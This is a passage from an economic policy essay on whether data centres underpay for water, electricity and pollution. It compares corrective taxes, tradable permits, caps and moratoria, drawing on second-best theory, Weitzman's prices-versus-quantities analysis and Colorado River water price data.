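The American cement industry is a less favourable case. In *Market-based emissions regulation and industry dynamics*, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan modelled it as a set of regional markets with few producers and estimated the effects of charging those producers for their carbon emissions. Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* summarises the results. If a ton of carbon dioxide does less than $40 of damage, charging the full amount makes society worse off. With damage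 of $30 a ton, making firms buy permits at that price costs society $18 billion. With damage of $45, the best tax is $15 a ton in inland markets and $5 on the coast. Inland producers face little foreign competition, so the gap between $45 and $15 is mostly due to market power. The best tax is lower on the coast because producers there also lose sales to importers who pay no tax.

In the cement model, emissions fall largely because firms make less cement. Data centres have more ways to respond, such as using more efficient chips and smaller models, or moving work to cleaner grids as Ren's group proposes. Oates and Strassmann's result is therefore the better guide to how a pollution tax would affect data centres.

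Buchanan's point is a stronger objection to the claim that too much computing is produced. A few companies sell the most capable AI models. One of them, Google, also designs its own chips, while most others depend heavily on Nvidia. In an invented example, a unit of computing sells for 100, which covers 50 for chips, 10 for electricity and 40 for everything else. If the electricity's full cost is 15, computing appears to be underpriced by 5. But if the chips cost only 25 to make, the full marginal cost is 80, and society would gain from more computing. Critics therefore cannot infer overproduction from the price of electricity alone. They can reply that electricity is still too cheap, and that data centres will waste some of it however much chip makers charge.

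### Benefits to outsiders

External benefits also weaken the argument that too much is produced. If each unit in the worked example also gave outsiders a benefit worth 20, competing makers would already be producing the right amount.

American utility regulation relies on a similar idea. Commissions spread the cost of new power plants and lines over all customers, on the assumption that everyone benefits from a growing grid. Martin and Peskoe think this assumption is wrong when much of the construction serves a handful of very rich companies. They also question whether utility regulators should decide who deserves a subsidy.

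Cheap electricity is a poor way to reward computing that benefits outsiders, because every kind of computing gets it. Krugman notes that cryptocurrency, which he thinks has no legitimate use, is also driving up data centres' demand for power. A low price helps a cryptocurrency miner as much per kilowatt-hour as it helps a laboratory looking for new drugs. A government that wanted more drug research could pay for the research directly and charge both the laboratory and the miner the full cost of their power.

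## The view that prices should be corrected and buyers left to choose

Many economists would charge everyone, including AI companies and alfalfa growers, the full cost of the water, power and clean air they use, and let buyers decide what is worth making. The government would then not have to decide, for example, whether a drug laboratory or a cryptocurrency miner deserves the power.

In *The Answer to the Data Center Wars Is "Get the Prices Right"* (2026), Craig Pirrong, an economist who writes the blog Streetwise Professor, calls for correct prices for grid connection, transmission, energy, reliability and water. He rejects a study that inferred data centres are harmless from the fact that states with many of them do not have higher electricity prices. Developers tend to build where power is cheap, and regulated retail rates reflect average costs, so they are a poor guide to how much the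 next data centre will add to costs. He would also end state tax breaks for data centres.

Pirrong says he knows little about the technical side of water but thinks he doesn't need to. He argues that because markets for water barely exist, its price is almost certainly wrong and data centres' use of it is almost certainly inefficient. This argument does not show how large the error is.

His list of prices leaves out pollution, and he wants governments to repeal climate rules that favour renewable power over fossil fuels. Leaving out pollution is hard to justify on his own reasoning. He wants data centres to pay for the power lines they need because otherwise other people would bear the cost, and other people also bear the cost of pollution.

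### Setting the price or setting the quantity

A government can correct a price in two main ways. It can charge a tax equal to the harm and let the amount of pollution adjust. Or it can set the total amount of pollution, divide it into rights that people can buy and sell, and let the price adjust.

Suppose two factories each emit 100 tons of pollution and the government wants to halve the total. The first factory can cut its emissions for $20 a ton and the second for $90 a ton. If the government orders each to cut 50 tons, the total cost is $5,500. If it gives each factory 50 one-ton permits and lets them trade, the second factory will pay up to $90 for a permit and the first will sell for anything above $20. The first factory then cuts all 100 tons and sells its permits, and the total cost falls to $2,000. A tax of $50 a ton would have the same effect. The government doesn't need to know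 which factory can cut its emissions more cheaply in either case.

The two methods differ when the government misjudges these costs. A tax sets the price companies pay to pollute, but total pollution may be higher or lower than expected, while permits fix the total and leave the price uncertain. Tradable rights therefore suit a river, which holds a limited amount of water each year. A tax suits carbon dioxide fairly well, because the damage from one more ton depends very little on how much everyone else emits that year.

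A company that gets its permits free still has a reason to cut pollution, because it can sell the permits it doesn't use, just as the makers in the worked example could resell the water they saved. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) note in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that many leading carbon-trading systems, including those of the European Union, China, California and South Korea, give permits away, mainly to discourage companies from moving to places with looser rules.

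Reason argues for trade in existing water rights. In the western United States, whoever first used the water has priority in a shortage, and owners can generally sell their rights separately from the land. Cities often buy them from farms. But a sale typically needs regulatory approval and hydrological studies, and third-party objections can delay or stop it. Reason wants western states to simplify approval and expand water banks, which make trading easier. In the East, where rights are less clearly defined, states would first have to establish what owners can sell.

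Some of these obstacles protect people outside the deal. Suppose a farm takes 100 acre-feet from a river and 40 of them drain back, where farms downstream use them. If the owner sells all 100 to a data centre that evaporates the water, the downstream farms lose 40 acre-feet without compensation. The owner should be able to sell only the 60 that the farm uses up, which somebody has to measure. Faster approval is an improvement only if it keeps this check.

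Most data centres buy water from a city utility, at a price that typically doesn't reflect scarcity. Reason proposes that utilities charge prices closer to water's scarcity value and make large projects pay for any new infrastructure or water sources they require. The possible gains from trade are large because agriculture uses roughly 85% of the West's water. If farms sold a tenth of their water, everyone else would have over 50% more. How much farms would sell depends on how they respond to price.

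### Taxing the harm and not the product

If computing causes pollution, the obvious remedy may seem to be a tax on computing. Most economists would tax the pollution instead.

Suppose two data centres each use 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Pollution from generating the first one's electricity does $10 of damage per megawatt-hour, and pollution from generating the second one's does $150. The average is $80, so the government taxes computing at $80 per megawatt-hour used. The tax raises $16 million a year, which equals the total damage, but it gives neither data centre a reason to move or change its electricity supplier.

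Suppose the second data centre could get power as clean as the first one's for an extra $30 per megawatt-hour. Under the computing tax it would owe $80 either way, so it would not spend the $30. Under a pollution tax, spending the $30 would cut its tax bill by $140, so it would buy the cleaner power. Society would be $110 better off for each megawatt-hour, or $11 million a year.

The computing tax also leads to the wrong amount of computing at both sites. A job that is worth $50 per megawatt-hour more than its other costs is worth running at the first data centre, where it does only $10 of damage, but the $80 tax stops it. A job worth $100 more than its other costs will go ahead at the second data centre, although it does $150 of damage.

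Changing electricity supplier reduces emissions only if it changes which power stations run. If a data centre signs a contract with an existing wind farm, and the wind farm's old customers go back to coal power, emissions don't fall. Charging power stations for their emissions avoids this problem, because a coal plant pays the charge no matter who buys its power. Data centres, steel mills and households then all pay for emissions through the price of electricity.

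There is also a general argument against taxing what firms buy from one another. *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (Diamond and Mirrlees, 1971) concludes that when every practical tax distorts somebody's choices, a government should raise money by taxing what consumers buy and leave sales between firms untaxed. For example, a tax on the steel in cars raises the price of cars and also encourages car makers to replace steel with materials that take more resources to produce. A tax on cars themselves could raise the same money without encouraging that switch, and without making cars any more expensive than the steel tax would.

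The proof assumes that firms earn no pure profit and that doubling all inputs doubles output. Neither assumption fits an industry in which one chip designer has great market power. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing pure profits directly where possible, because a tax on returns above what an investor needs does not discourage the investment. High profits in AI are therefore a weak argument for taxing the electricity it uses.

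Korinek and Lockwood also include taxes on external costs among the main lessons of tax theory. These taxes are consistent with leaving inputs untaxed, because both policies aim at efficient production. An ordinary tax on steel raises its price above its full cost, so firms use too little of it. Firms use too much coal power because its price is below its full cost, and a pollution tax corrects this by raising the price to the right level. Efficient production therefore implies no special tax on harmless inputs and a heavy tax on very dirty ones.

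### Taxes and permits aimed at AI

Few countries charge for all their pollution, so some economists propose measures for data centres alone. Hebous and Vernon-Lin (2024), in *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging*, calculate that a tax on data centres' electricity would have to be $32 per megawatt-hour to cover carbon emissions, or $52 to cover local air pollution as well. The tax could raise up to $18 billion a year worldwide. A 450-megawatt data centre running at full power would owe about $205 million a year at the higher rate.

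This tax would make data centres more careful with electricity, but it has the same weakness as the computing tax in the example. Both data centres would pay $52, although the cleaner one causes $10 of damage and the dirtier one causes $150. Bornstein and Bedi object that such a tax unfairly penalises data centres that rely on clean energy and encourages companies to move to avoid it. Hebous and Vernon-Lin anticipate part of this objection and suggest credits for companies that contract directly for zero-emission power. They would prefer countries to set a carbon price together and apply it to everyone.

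Setting different rates for different places would also help. Hebous (2023), in *Cryptocarbon*, put the average corrective tax for cryptocurrency miners at $87 per megawatt-hour, including air pollution, but found that the right rate varied by country with the source of the electricity. Within a large country, it would also vary by region and hour.

Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on electricity used rewards efficiency, while a tax on the capacity a data centre reserves rewards steady, predictable demand. Electricity use is easy to measure because utilities already meter it, but separating AI from other computing is much harder. For example, they ask whether the electricity used to produce a search engine's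 results counts as AI use if those results later help to train a model. A tax on pollution avoids this problem because the damage is the same whatever the electricity was used for.

Another proposal is to tax AI by the token, the small piece of text in which companies measure and sell a model's output. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) supports this as a way to raise revenue. About three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, and AI may shrink that base. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only final users, for the reason Diamond and Mirrlees gave, and they compare a tax on computing hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the article.

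Korinek and Lockwood say they are not analysing how taxes could correct harm, and a token tax would correct very little of it. A fixed fee per token would be the same whether a region's electricity is clean or dirty. It would also be the same for small models as for large ones, which use far more power, so it would not encourage the switch to smaller models that Krugman wants. Businesses would pay no tax on the AI they use to make other things, however dirty its electricity.

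Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable allowances for inference, the computing that a finished model does for its users. They would exempt the training of new models to avoid holding back research. Each large company would get a free allowance of power, which it could use, sell or save for later years. The allowance would equal the company's amount of computation times a benchmark for power per calculation times an adjustment factor. A company that beats the benchmark would have allowances left over to sell, which Bornstein and Bedi hope would help small, efficient firms compete.

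They prove that companies would do less computing under this system. In their model, a company that pays a price *a* for each calculation performs (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) calculations, where *k* describes how extra computation improves performance. If each calculation also uses up an allowance worth *b*, the number falls to (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). When *k* is 1 and *b* equals *a*, the company performs 29% fewer calculations.

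However, the proof treats each company's allowance as fixed, while the proposed formula gives a company more allowances when it computes more. Under that formula, a company exactly at the benchmark would receive enough allowances to cover each extra calculation, so it would have no reason to compute less. A company twice as efficient as the benchmark would receive twice what it needs for each extra calculation and could sell half, so computing more would earn it money. Basing allowances on past computation would only delay this effect.

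The system would therefore reward companies for using less power per calculation without firmly limiting total power use. It also counts power, not pollution. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that regulators could use the adjustment factor to favour clean energy, but unless they did, the allowances would be as unfair to clean sites as the tax the pair criticise. Allowances based on a fixed past year would restore the incentive to compute less, since a company could not get more by expanding, but newcomers would start with none.

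### When correcting one price makes things worse

Each of these proposals corrects some prices and leaves others wrong. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for an efficient economy cannot be met, meeting the others is no longer generally the best policy. Correcting a single price may therefore leave people worse off. Economists call this the problem of the second best, and Buchanan's warning about taxing a monopolist's pollution is an example.

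*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) compares the theory to baking a chocolate cake without chocolate. Following the rest of the recipe is not the best plan, and it may be better to buy a cake. Lancaster's example was an economy with a competitive industry, a monopoly the government cannot control and a monopoly it regulates. He showed that the regulator should generally set the price above marginal cost. People already buy too little from the uncontrolled monopoly because it charges too much, and a low price for the regulated good would draw even more customers away from that monopoly.

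Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, considers an economy with three goods that count equally in people's welfare. One good has a 10% tax that nobody can remove, and another is untaxed. The best tax on the third good is then about 4.6%, and abolishing any tax on it of up to 9.6% makes people worse off. If the fixed tax is 100%, the best tax on the third good is about 26%, and abolishing any tax on it of up to 61% makes people worse off.

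The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that governments should often follow the usual rules anyway. If officials do not know whether a price should be above or below marginal cost, a move in either direction is as likely to hurt as to help, and Ng thought the possible loss was larger than the possible gain. Lipsey replies that this assumes the price starts at marginal cost. Real prices rarely do, so by Ng's reasoning officials should leave every price where it is. Lipsey concludes that no general rule is available and that officials need to know how the particular markets affect one another.

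Much of this is known for water and electricity in data centres. The two are substitutes in cooling, both may be too cheap, and analysts can estimate how much of one replaces the other.

### Water or electricity for cooling

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. They can also use outside air or chillers, which work like large air conditioners, but this usually takes more electricity. If a city raises the price of water while pollution from power stations remains free, operators have a reason to save water by causing more pollution.

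Evaporating a gallon of water carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A chiller that removes four units of heat for each unit of electricity needs about 0.6 kilowatt-hours to remove that much. Saving an acre-foot of water by using a chiller instead of evaporation therefore takes about 200 megawatt-hours, or somewhat less after subtracting the electricity the evaporative system's fans and pumps would have used. In mild weather, outside air provides most of the cooling, so much less extra electricity is needed. The table assumes 16 megawatt-hours for mild weather and a power price of $70 per megawatt-hour. It values pollution at the two levels from the earlier example and at Hebous and Vernon-Lin's $52.

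| Weather | Extra electricity per acre-foot saved | Cost to the operator | Pollution damage at $10 per MWh | At $52 per MWh | At $150 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 16 MWh | $1,120 | $160 | $832 | $2,400 |
| Hot | 200 MWh | $14,000 | $2,000 | $10,400 | $30,000 |

Suppose a city charges $500 for an acre-foot of water that is worth $1,500 to the next best user. In mild weather, data center operators will cool by evaporating water, because avoiding it would cost them $1,120 per acre-foot saved. If the city raises the price to $1,500, they will switch to air cooling. If pollution damage is $52 per megawatt-hour, the switch saves water worth $1,500 but costs $1,952 in electricity and pollution, so correcting only the price of water wastes $452 per acre-foot.

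If operators also had to pay for the pollution, air cooling would cost them $1,952 and they would keep using water. Where the power is clean enough to cause only $10 of damage per megawatt-hour, the full cost of air cooling is $1,280, and the higher water price is an improvement even if nobody charges for pollution.

A city that cannot tax pollution could account for it in the price of water. In the example with damage of $52, it would charge the scarcity value of $1,500 less the $832 of pollution caused by saving an acre-foot, or $668. But that price is right only for water that operators save by using more electricity. An operator who could fix a leak should face the full $1,500, so a lower price for all water would cause some waste. This is a good reason to correct both prices where possible.

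In hot weather, a water price of $1,500 an acre-foot would not change how operators cool computers, because each acre-foot they evaporate saves them about $14,000 of electricity. Companies also give up water for reasons other than price, such as local opposition. Microsoft's promise to build only zero-water data centres in Arizona applies even on the hottest days. If its designs need as much extra electricity as the table assumes, each acre-foot saved on those days costs about $24,400 in electricity and pollution. That is 16 times what the water is worth in the example, though water may be worth far more in a town whose supply is close to its limit. If the power station evaporates 0.3 gallons per kilowatt-hour, generating the extra electricity uses up nearly a fifth of the water that the data centre saves.

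### Whether correct prices are politically possible

Pirrong does not expect governments to follow his advice. Water and power are heavily regulated, and he thinks prices are wrong because voters and interest groups want them that way. He expects concern about affordability to make matters worse. On water, he predicts that governments will either ban data centres or leave them unrestricted, because they lack the prices that would allow anything in between.

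This is a serious objection to any plan that requires every price to be right. But much of the resistance comes from people who would have to pay more, and governments can compensate them while keeping the higher price. If electricity rises by 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $300 more. If the government sends every household $300, the average household is no worse off, and it still saves the extra 3 cents on each kilowatt-hour it does without. Faivre and Cen caution that tax revenue does not go to the people who bear the harm unless the law requires it.

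Free tradable rights can also win over existing users, which helps explain why so many carbon markets began by giving permits away. They might also answer Hanemann's objection that people will not accept a higher water price as a signal of scarcity. A city could give each user an allotment at the ordinary rate and buy back any unused part at the scarcity value. Taxes also have a procedural advantage in the United States because, as Faivre and Cen note, Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, while many other bills need a larger one.

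Pirrong thinks data centres build too little of their own generating capacity when grid power is underpriced. Suppose grid power has a full cost of $100 per megawatt-hour, a data centre pays $70 for it, and generating its own would cost $85. The data centre will buy from the grid, which wastes $15 per megawatt-hour, the difference between $100 and $85. When a reader asked whether states should require data centres to supply their own power, Pirrong answered that he would rather leave the choice to companies facing accurate prices. But he doubts that companies will face accurate prices, so he accepts that a requirement may be the second-best policy.

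In this example the requirement saves $15 per megawatt-hour. At a site where generating power costs $130, it would waste $30. Pollution can also reverse the result. Pirrong favours gas generation beside the data centre, as at xAI's site in Memphis. If such a plant does $20 more damage per megawatt-hour than the grid power it replaces, adding that damage to the $85 option brings it to $105, and the requirement wastes $5 instead of saving $15.

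He uses similar reasoning to defend subsidies for gas power stations in Texas, which he supported reluctantly because tax credits for renewable power had already distorted the market. But supporters of those credits can likewise argue that the credits make up for pollution that coal and gas plants do not pay for. Which subsidy does more good depends on how much damage the pollution does and how much more an unreliable supply would cost.

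## The view that prices cannot decide what is worth making

If a government corrected every price, water and power would still go to whoever bid the most. Some critics object to this rule because a bid depends on the bidder's wealth as well as on what the water or power would be used for. They think a community should be able to decide through debate how to use its water and power.

### What a bid measures

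Suppose a household with an income of $20,000 would pay up to $10 for another thousand gallons of water for washing. A household with an income of $400,000 would pay up to $40 for the same water to keep a fountain running. Under the efficiency rule, the water should go to the fountain, because that use is worth $30 more.

Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who has twice as much money. On that assumption, a dollar matters 20 times as much to the poorer household, so its $10 bid represents as much well-being as a $200 bid from the richer one. Giving the water to the fountain then takes away five times as much well-being as it adds.

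A data centre's bid for power likewise depends on what its customers will pay for computing. A data centre generating a picture for a rich user's amusement can therefore outbid a poor family that wants to run an air conditioner.

Economists usually reply that the government should redistribute money rather than change the price. If the poorer household owned the thousand gallons and could sell them, it would probably take the $40 and be better off than if it had to keep the water. This reply works well for water used for washing but poorly for drinking water, because a household may refuse any sum for the last few litres it needs to live, even though its income limits what it could pay for them.

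Weitzman (1974), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective*, found that prices are better at getting a scarce good to the people who need it most when needs vary widely and incomes are fairly equal, and that rationing is better when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal. People need roughly the same amount of water for drinking and washing, but their other uses vary widely, which suggests rationing the first few gallons and pricing the rest.

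A city can do this with a low-cost basic allowance. Suppose water costs $4 per thousand gallons to deliver and its full cost, including scarcity value, is $10. The city charges each household $1 per thousand for the first 3,000 gallons a month and $10 per thousand after that. A household that uses 6,000 gallons pays $33 instead of $60, but it still saves $10 if it uses a thousand gallons less. The $33 covers the $24 cost of delivery, so the city doesn't need to raise taxes. Households that use less than the allowance save only $1 by using a thousand gallons less, unless the city buys back what they leave unused. Large families need a bigger allowance.

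A government might not do any of this, and a household whose bill goes up gets no help from a payment that is never made.

### Water as a right

Some people think everyone's basic needs should be met first, however much others would pay. In *The human right to water and sanitation* (28 July 2010), the UN General Assembly recognised safe drinking water and sanitation as a human right. The vote was 122 to none, with 41 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Recognizing Access to Clean Water, Sanitation*. The resolution, which is not legally binding, calls on governments and international organisations to provide money and technology, particularly to developing countries. At the time, about 884 million people lacked safe drinking water.

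Chatham House's *AI water usage requires governments to rethink their approach to water* (2026) argues that this right needs protection as AI grows, and that public water services should put homes and vulnerable users first. It reports that 84% of proposed British data centres are in areas likely to be short of water by 2040.

The right to water covers a small amount of water. If each person needs 100 litres a day, an acre-foot is enough for about 34 people for a year. A city that cut off homes to supply a data centre would violate the right, but once every home has enough, the right gives no basis for choosing between a data centre and an almond farm. The right also does not require water to be free, since the resolution's word is "affordable".

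The blog Tax Research UK extends the argument to electricity. It questions why AI companies should have a right to energy when people may go without, and raises the question of whether governments should ration AI's energy and cap its water. It also calls for data centres to pay the extra costs they impose, which would correct prices. Someone who supports such charges could still want limits on AI's use if companies could afford the full cost and poor households could not.

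### Buyers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks willingness to pay would be the wrong test for many public questions even if everyone had the same income. In his 1981 essay *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, he describes asking his students about Mineral King, a wild valley in California where Disney planned a ski resort. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many more would go if Disney built the resort. But nearly all thought the government was wrong to allow it.

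Sagoff sees no contradiction here, because the students wanted the resort as consumers and opposed it as citizens. A want can be strong or weak, but an opinion about what the country should do can also be right or wrong, and people defend it with reasons. An economist who asks how much the students would pay to stop the resort treats their opinion as one more want, which is like deciding a criminal trial by asking jurors how much they would pay for each verdict.

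Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, using some and respecting or loving others. She says markets suit things that people value for their use. Markets respond to wants that people can pay to satisfy, without distinguishing urgent needs from whims. A dissatisfied buyer can only go elsewhere, not try to persuade others as a citizen can.

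Anderson's argument also applies to how economists measure the full cost. Officials often put a money value on deaths from pollution based on the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. She points out that many workers take such jobs because they have families to support, so their choice does not show that they place little value on their own safety. If she is right, a pollution tax based on those figures may be too low.

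Both philosophers are more persuasive about whether to do something than about how much of it to do. At Mineral King, the government had to make a yes-or-no decision about a single place. Someone who concludes that AI is good or bad for society still has to decide how many megawatts it should get, and to decide sensibly, they need to know what each megawatt costs. Voting also has faults. A vote does not show how much the result matters to the voter, and a majority can shut out a use simply because it dislikes the users, as in Masley's example of the Protestant churches.

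Recent ballots show how hard it is to tell whether people are judging as citizens or as consumers. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counts 46 measures limiting data centres and one favouring them by 13 November. Many voters presumably use the services that data centres run, so they may be judging as citizens, like Sagoff's students. But they may also be judging as consumers, who expect noise and higher bills from a nearby data centre and can use the same services wherever it is built.

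### When a limit works better than a price

There is also an economic argument for limits that does not depend on wealth or rights. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, also from 1974, Weitzman asked whether a government should set the price of an activity or its amount when it doesn't know how much cutting back will cost people. He found that setting the amount is better if the harm from one more unit rises faster, as the total grows, than the cost of cutting one more unit does as people cut back.

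His formula for the advantage of a price over a fixed amount is σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²). σ² measures uncertainty about the cost of cutting back by one more unit, and C″ is how fast that cost rises. B″, which is negative, is how fast the benefit of each further cut falls. If B″ is larger in size than C″, the result is negative and a fixed amount is better. Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it affects both methods equally, unless it is linked to the uncertainty about cost.

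Suppose an aquifer is close to running out. People can safely pump 100,000 acre-feet a year, but each acre-foot beyond that draws in salt water and does $1,000 of damage. At a charge of $100 an acre-foot, users would pump 120,000 acre-feet if demand is high and 80,000 if it is low. Each extra dollar on the charge reduces pumping by 1,000 acre-feet. High and low demand are equally likely, and the government has to act before it knows which will occur.

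A cap of 100,000 acre-feet gives the best result whether demand is high or low. The best single charge is $120 an acre-foot, which is just enough to prevent damage when demand is high. When demand is low, that charge cuts pumping to 60,000 acre-feet, so users lose 40,000 that they could have pumped safely. That water is worth an average of $100 an acre-foot to them, so the charge wastes $4 million, ignoring any value in saving the water for later. A charge of $100 is riskier because, if demand is high, users pump 20,000 acre-feet too many, which does $20 million of damage and is worth only $2.2 million to them.

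Suppose instead that every acre-foot does $100 of damage, however much people pump. A charge of $100 per acre-foot then gives the best result whether demand is high or low, and the cap wastes $200,000 a year. The cap prevents some pumping worth slightly more than $100 when demand is high and allows some worth slightly less when demand is low.

Weitzman gives the example of a river with just enough pollution to make it unfit for swimming. He also notes that prices have an advantage when there are many independent polluters, though a cap with tradable shares has the same advantage, as in the earlier example of the two factories.

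A cap can fail if nobody knows where the threshold is. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report that Weitzman later found taxes better than quotas for fisheries when it is uncertain how many young fish a stock will produce, because a quota cannot guarantee that enough fish escape. A cap on pumping from an aquifer likewise needs good measurements, and the government must be able to lower the cap if the water level in wells keeps dropping.

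This argument supports limiting how much water people pump, but doesn't settle whether a farm or a data centre should get the water. The same reasoning could justify limiting new connections to a grid that is near capacity, where a little more demand could cause blackouts. Depp's argument for equal treatment would require that limit to cover factories too.

### Current limits on data centres

Many of the limits that American politicians have adopted or proposed in 2026 apply specifically to data centres.

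| Measure | Data centres covered | When the pause ends | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | 50 megawatts or more | When the state completes an environmental review | In force since 14 July 2026 |
| New York bill | Over 20 megawatts | After one year | Passed on 4 June; unsigned on 2 September |
| Maine bill | Over 20 megawatts | November 2027 | Vetoed on 24 April |
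| Federal bill | Used for AI at scale, or over 20 megawatts with high-power racks or liquid cooling | When Congress passes laws that meet its conditions and end the pause | In House committees since 24 June |

New York's order is the first statewide pause on data centre permitting. It suspends only certain state environmental permits, so a project that needs just local permits may go ahead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes. The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of requests from data centres to connect to the state's grid.

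The legislature's own bill would do more to correct prices, because it would create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, listed it among the bills Governor Hochul had yet to decide on. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, expects her to veto it by the end of the year.

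The order exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. This exemption is hard to justify if the only aim is to limit pollution or grid costs, because a hospital's computers use power in the same way as an advertising company's. It makes sense if the state has decided that some uses are worth more than their users bid. Sagoff wants citizens to make this sort of decision, while advocates of price correction want governments to avoid it.

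Governor Janet Mills vetoed a bill to impose a statewide moratorium on data centres in Maine. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that the bill had far fewer supporters than the two-thirds needed to override the veto. Mills supports a temporary pause in principle. Her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* says she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The developers planned to use the mill's existing water and electrical equipment, and the town wanted the jobs. On the day of the veto, Mills also signed a law that excludes data centres from the state's business tax incentives.

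By June, legislators had proposed pauses on data centres in at least a dozen more states, according to *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026). *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11% of recent state and federal bills on data centres would create or increase incentives to attract them, down from about 32% in Bernard's review a year earlier.

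The federal proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate, goes furthest. It would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until new laws require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and nine colleagues introduced a U.S. House of Representatives bill, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in June. In March, the Associated Press had judged the legislation unlikely to advance, in a report carried by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

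Correct prices would not satisfy the Senate text, under which no new AI data centre could raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen the threat of climate change after the pause. A data centre that pays the full cost of its power can still raise other people's bills, as in the earlier bulk-market example, and one that pays a carbon tax equal to the damage still emits carbon. The text would also let communities reject a project whatever its owner offered to pay.

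### The implied price of a ban

A ban also puts an implicit price on the harm it prevents. Suppose a 50-megawatt data centre running at full power would use 438,000 megawatt-hours a year and be worth $40 million a year to its owner and customers after all their costs. Banning it would give up about $91 of value for each megawatt-hour avoided.

If the data centre's unpaid costs are $52 per megawatt-hour, the ban costs more than the harm it prevents. If they are $150, the ban is better than doing nothing, but a corrective tax of $150 would also stop the project, unless the owner could find cleaner power. If the owner builds in another state instead, the ban prevents only the difference in harm between the two sites. Moving the data centre from a place where its power does $52 of damage per megawatt-hour to one where it does $150 increases the harm.

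Sagoff would not accept $91 as a measure of what the computing is worth to society, because it is based on what customers will pay. Supporters of a ban can still use the figure to judge whether their reasons justify giving up that much.

A pause does less harm than a permanent ban, because the data centre can still open later. The delay may be worthwhile if a state uses it to correct its rates before companies sign long contracts. New York's order gives officials until 12 February 2027 to publish a comprehensive proposal on connecting very large electricity users.

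## What farms, cities and data centres pay for water

Whether a tax, a cap or a ban does more good than harm depends on how far the current price is below the full cost. Some of the best evidence on water comes from the lower Colorado River basin, where farms, cities and data centres compete for a shrinking supply. Farms take most of the cheapest water there. Data centres take comparatively little, but a single one can use up a town's spare capacity.

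### Wholesale prices on the lower Colorado

*Free Water While It Lasts*, a December 2025 study by Garrison, Gold and colleagues, compared what water districts and city utilities in Arizona, California and Nevada pay their suppliers. It covers 217 transactions, through which 172 districts and utilities obtained an average of 16.4 million acre-feet a year. Districts that mainly serve farms paid a volume-weighted average of $30.32 an acre-foot, while those that mainly serve cities paid $512.01. About 44% of the water cost less than $1 an acre-foot, and the most expensive cost $2,870.

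Nearly a quarter of the water, about 4 million acre-feet, went to five farm districts at no charge. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs many of the West's dams and canals, supplied it. The Imperial Irrigation District, in the desert of southeastern California, received 2.5 million acre-feet. The other four districts were Coachella Valley and Palo Verde in California, Unit B in Arizona and Truckee-Carson in Nevada.

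The price depends heavily on the source:

| Source | Farm districts pay per acre-foot | City utilities pay per acre-foot |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado River, taken directly | $0.04 | $0.30 |
| Colorado River, through the Central Arizona Project | none bought | $227.93 |
| Central Valley Project (federal, in California) | $37.60 | $47.02 |
| State Water Project (California) | $95.03 | $364.38 |
| Other, including resold water | $152.24 | $956.66 |

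Farms and cities that buy from the same federal project pay similar prices. Cities pay more overall mainly because they buy so much of their water from other sellers, which account for about 85% of their spending in the study. Without those sellers, the city average drops to about $142 an acre-foot and the farm average to about $21, so cities pay about 7 times as much as farms rather than 17 times.

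Much of the resold water has been sold several times, and each seller adds the cost of moving it and sometimes a profit. Garrison and colleagues count the water again at each sale, so the region withdrew less than their total of 16.4 million acre-feet. City water also tends to travel farther. The State Water Project pumps water over the Tehachapi Mountains to reach Southern California's cities, while many of its farm customers are on the near side. The Metropolitan Water District, which supplies those cities, pays $0.25 an acre-foot for Colorado River water but must then lift it more than 1,600 feet.

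The study covers only wholesale prices. Even a district that gets its water free has to run its canals, so $30.32 is not what a farmer pays. The study also leaves out groundwater and water that users take from rivers under their own rights. As a result, farms and cities have roughly equal shares of the water in the study, although farms use about 80% of the region's supply.

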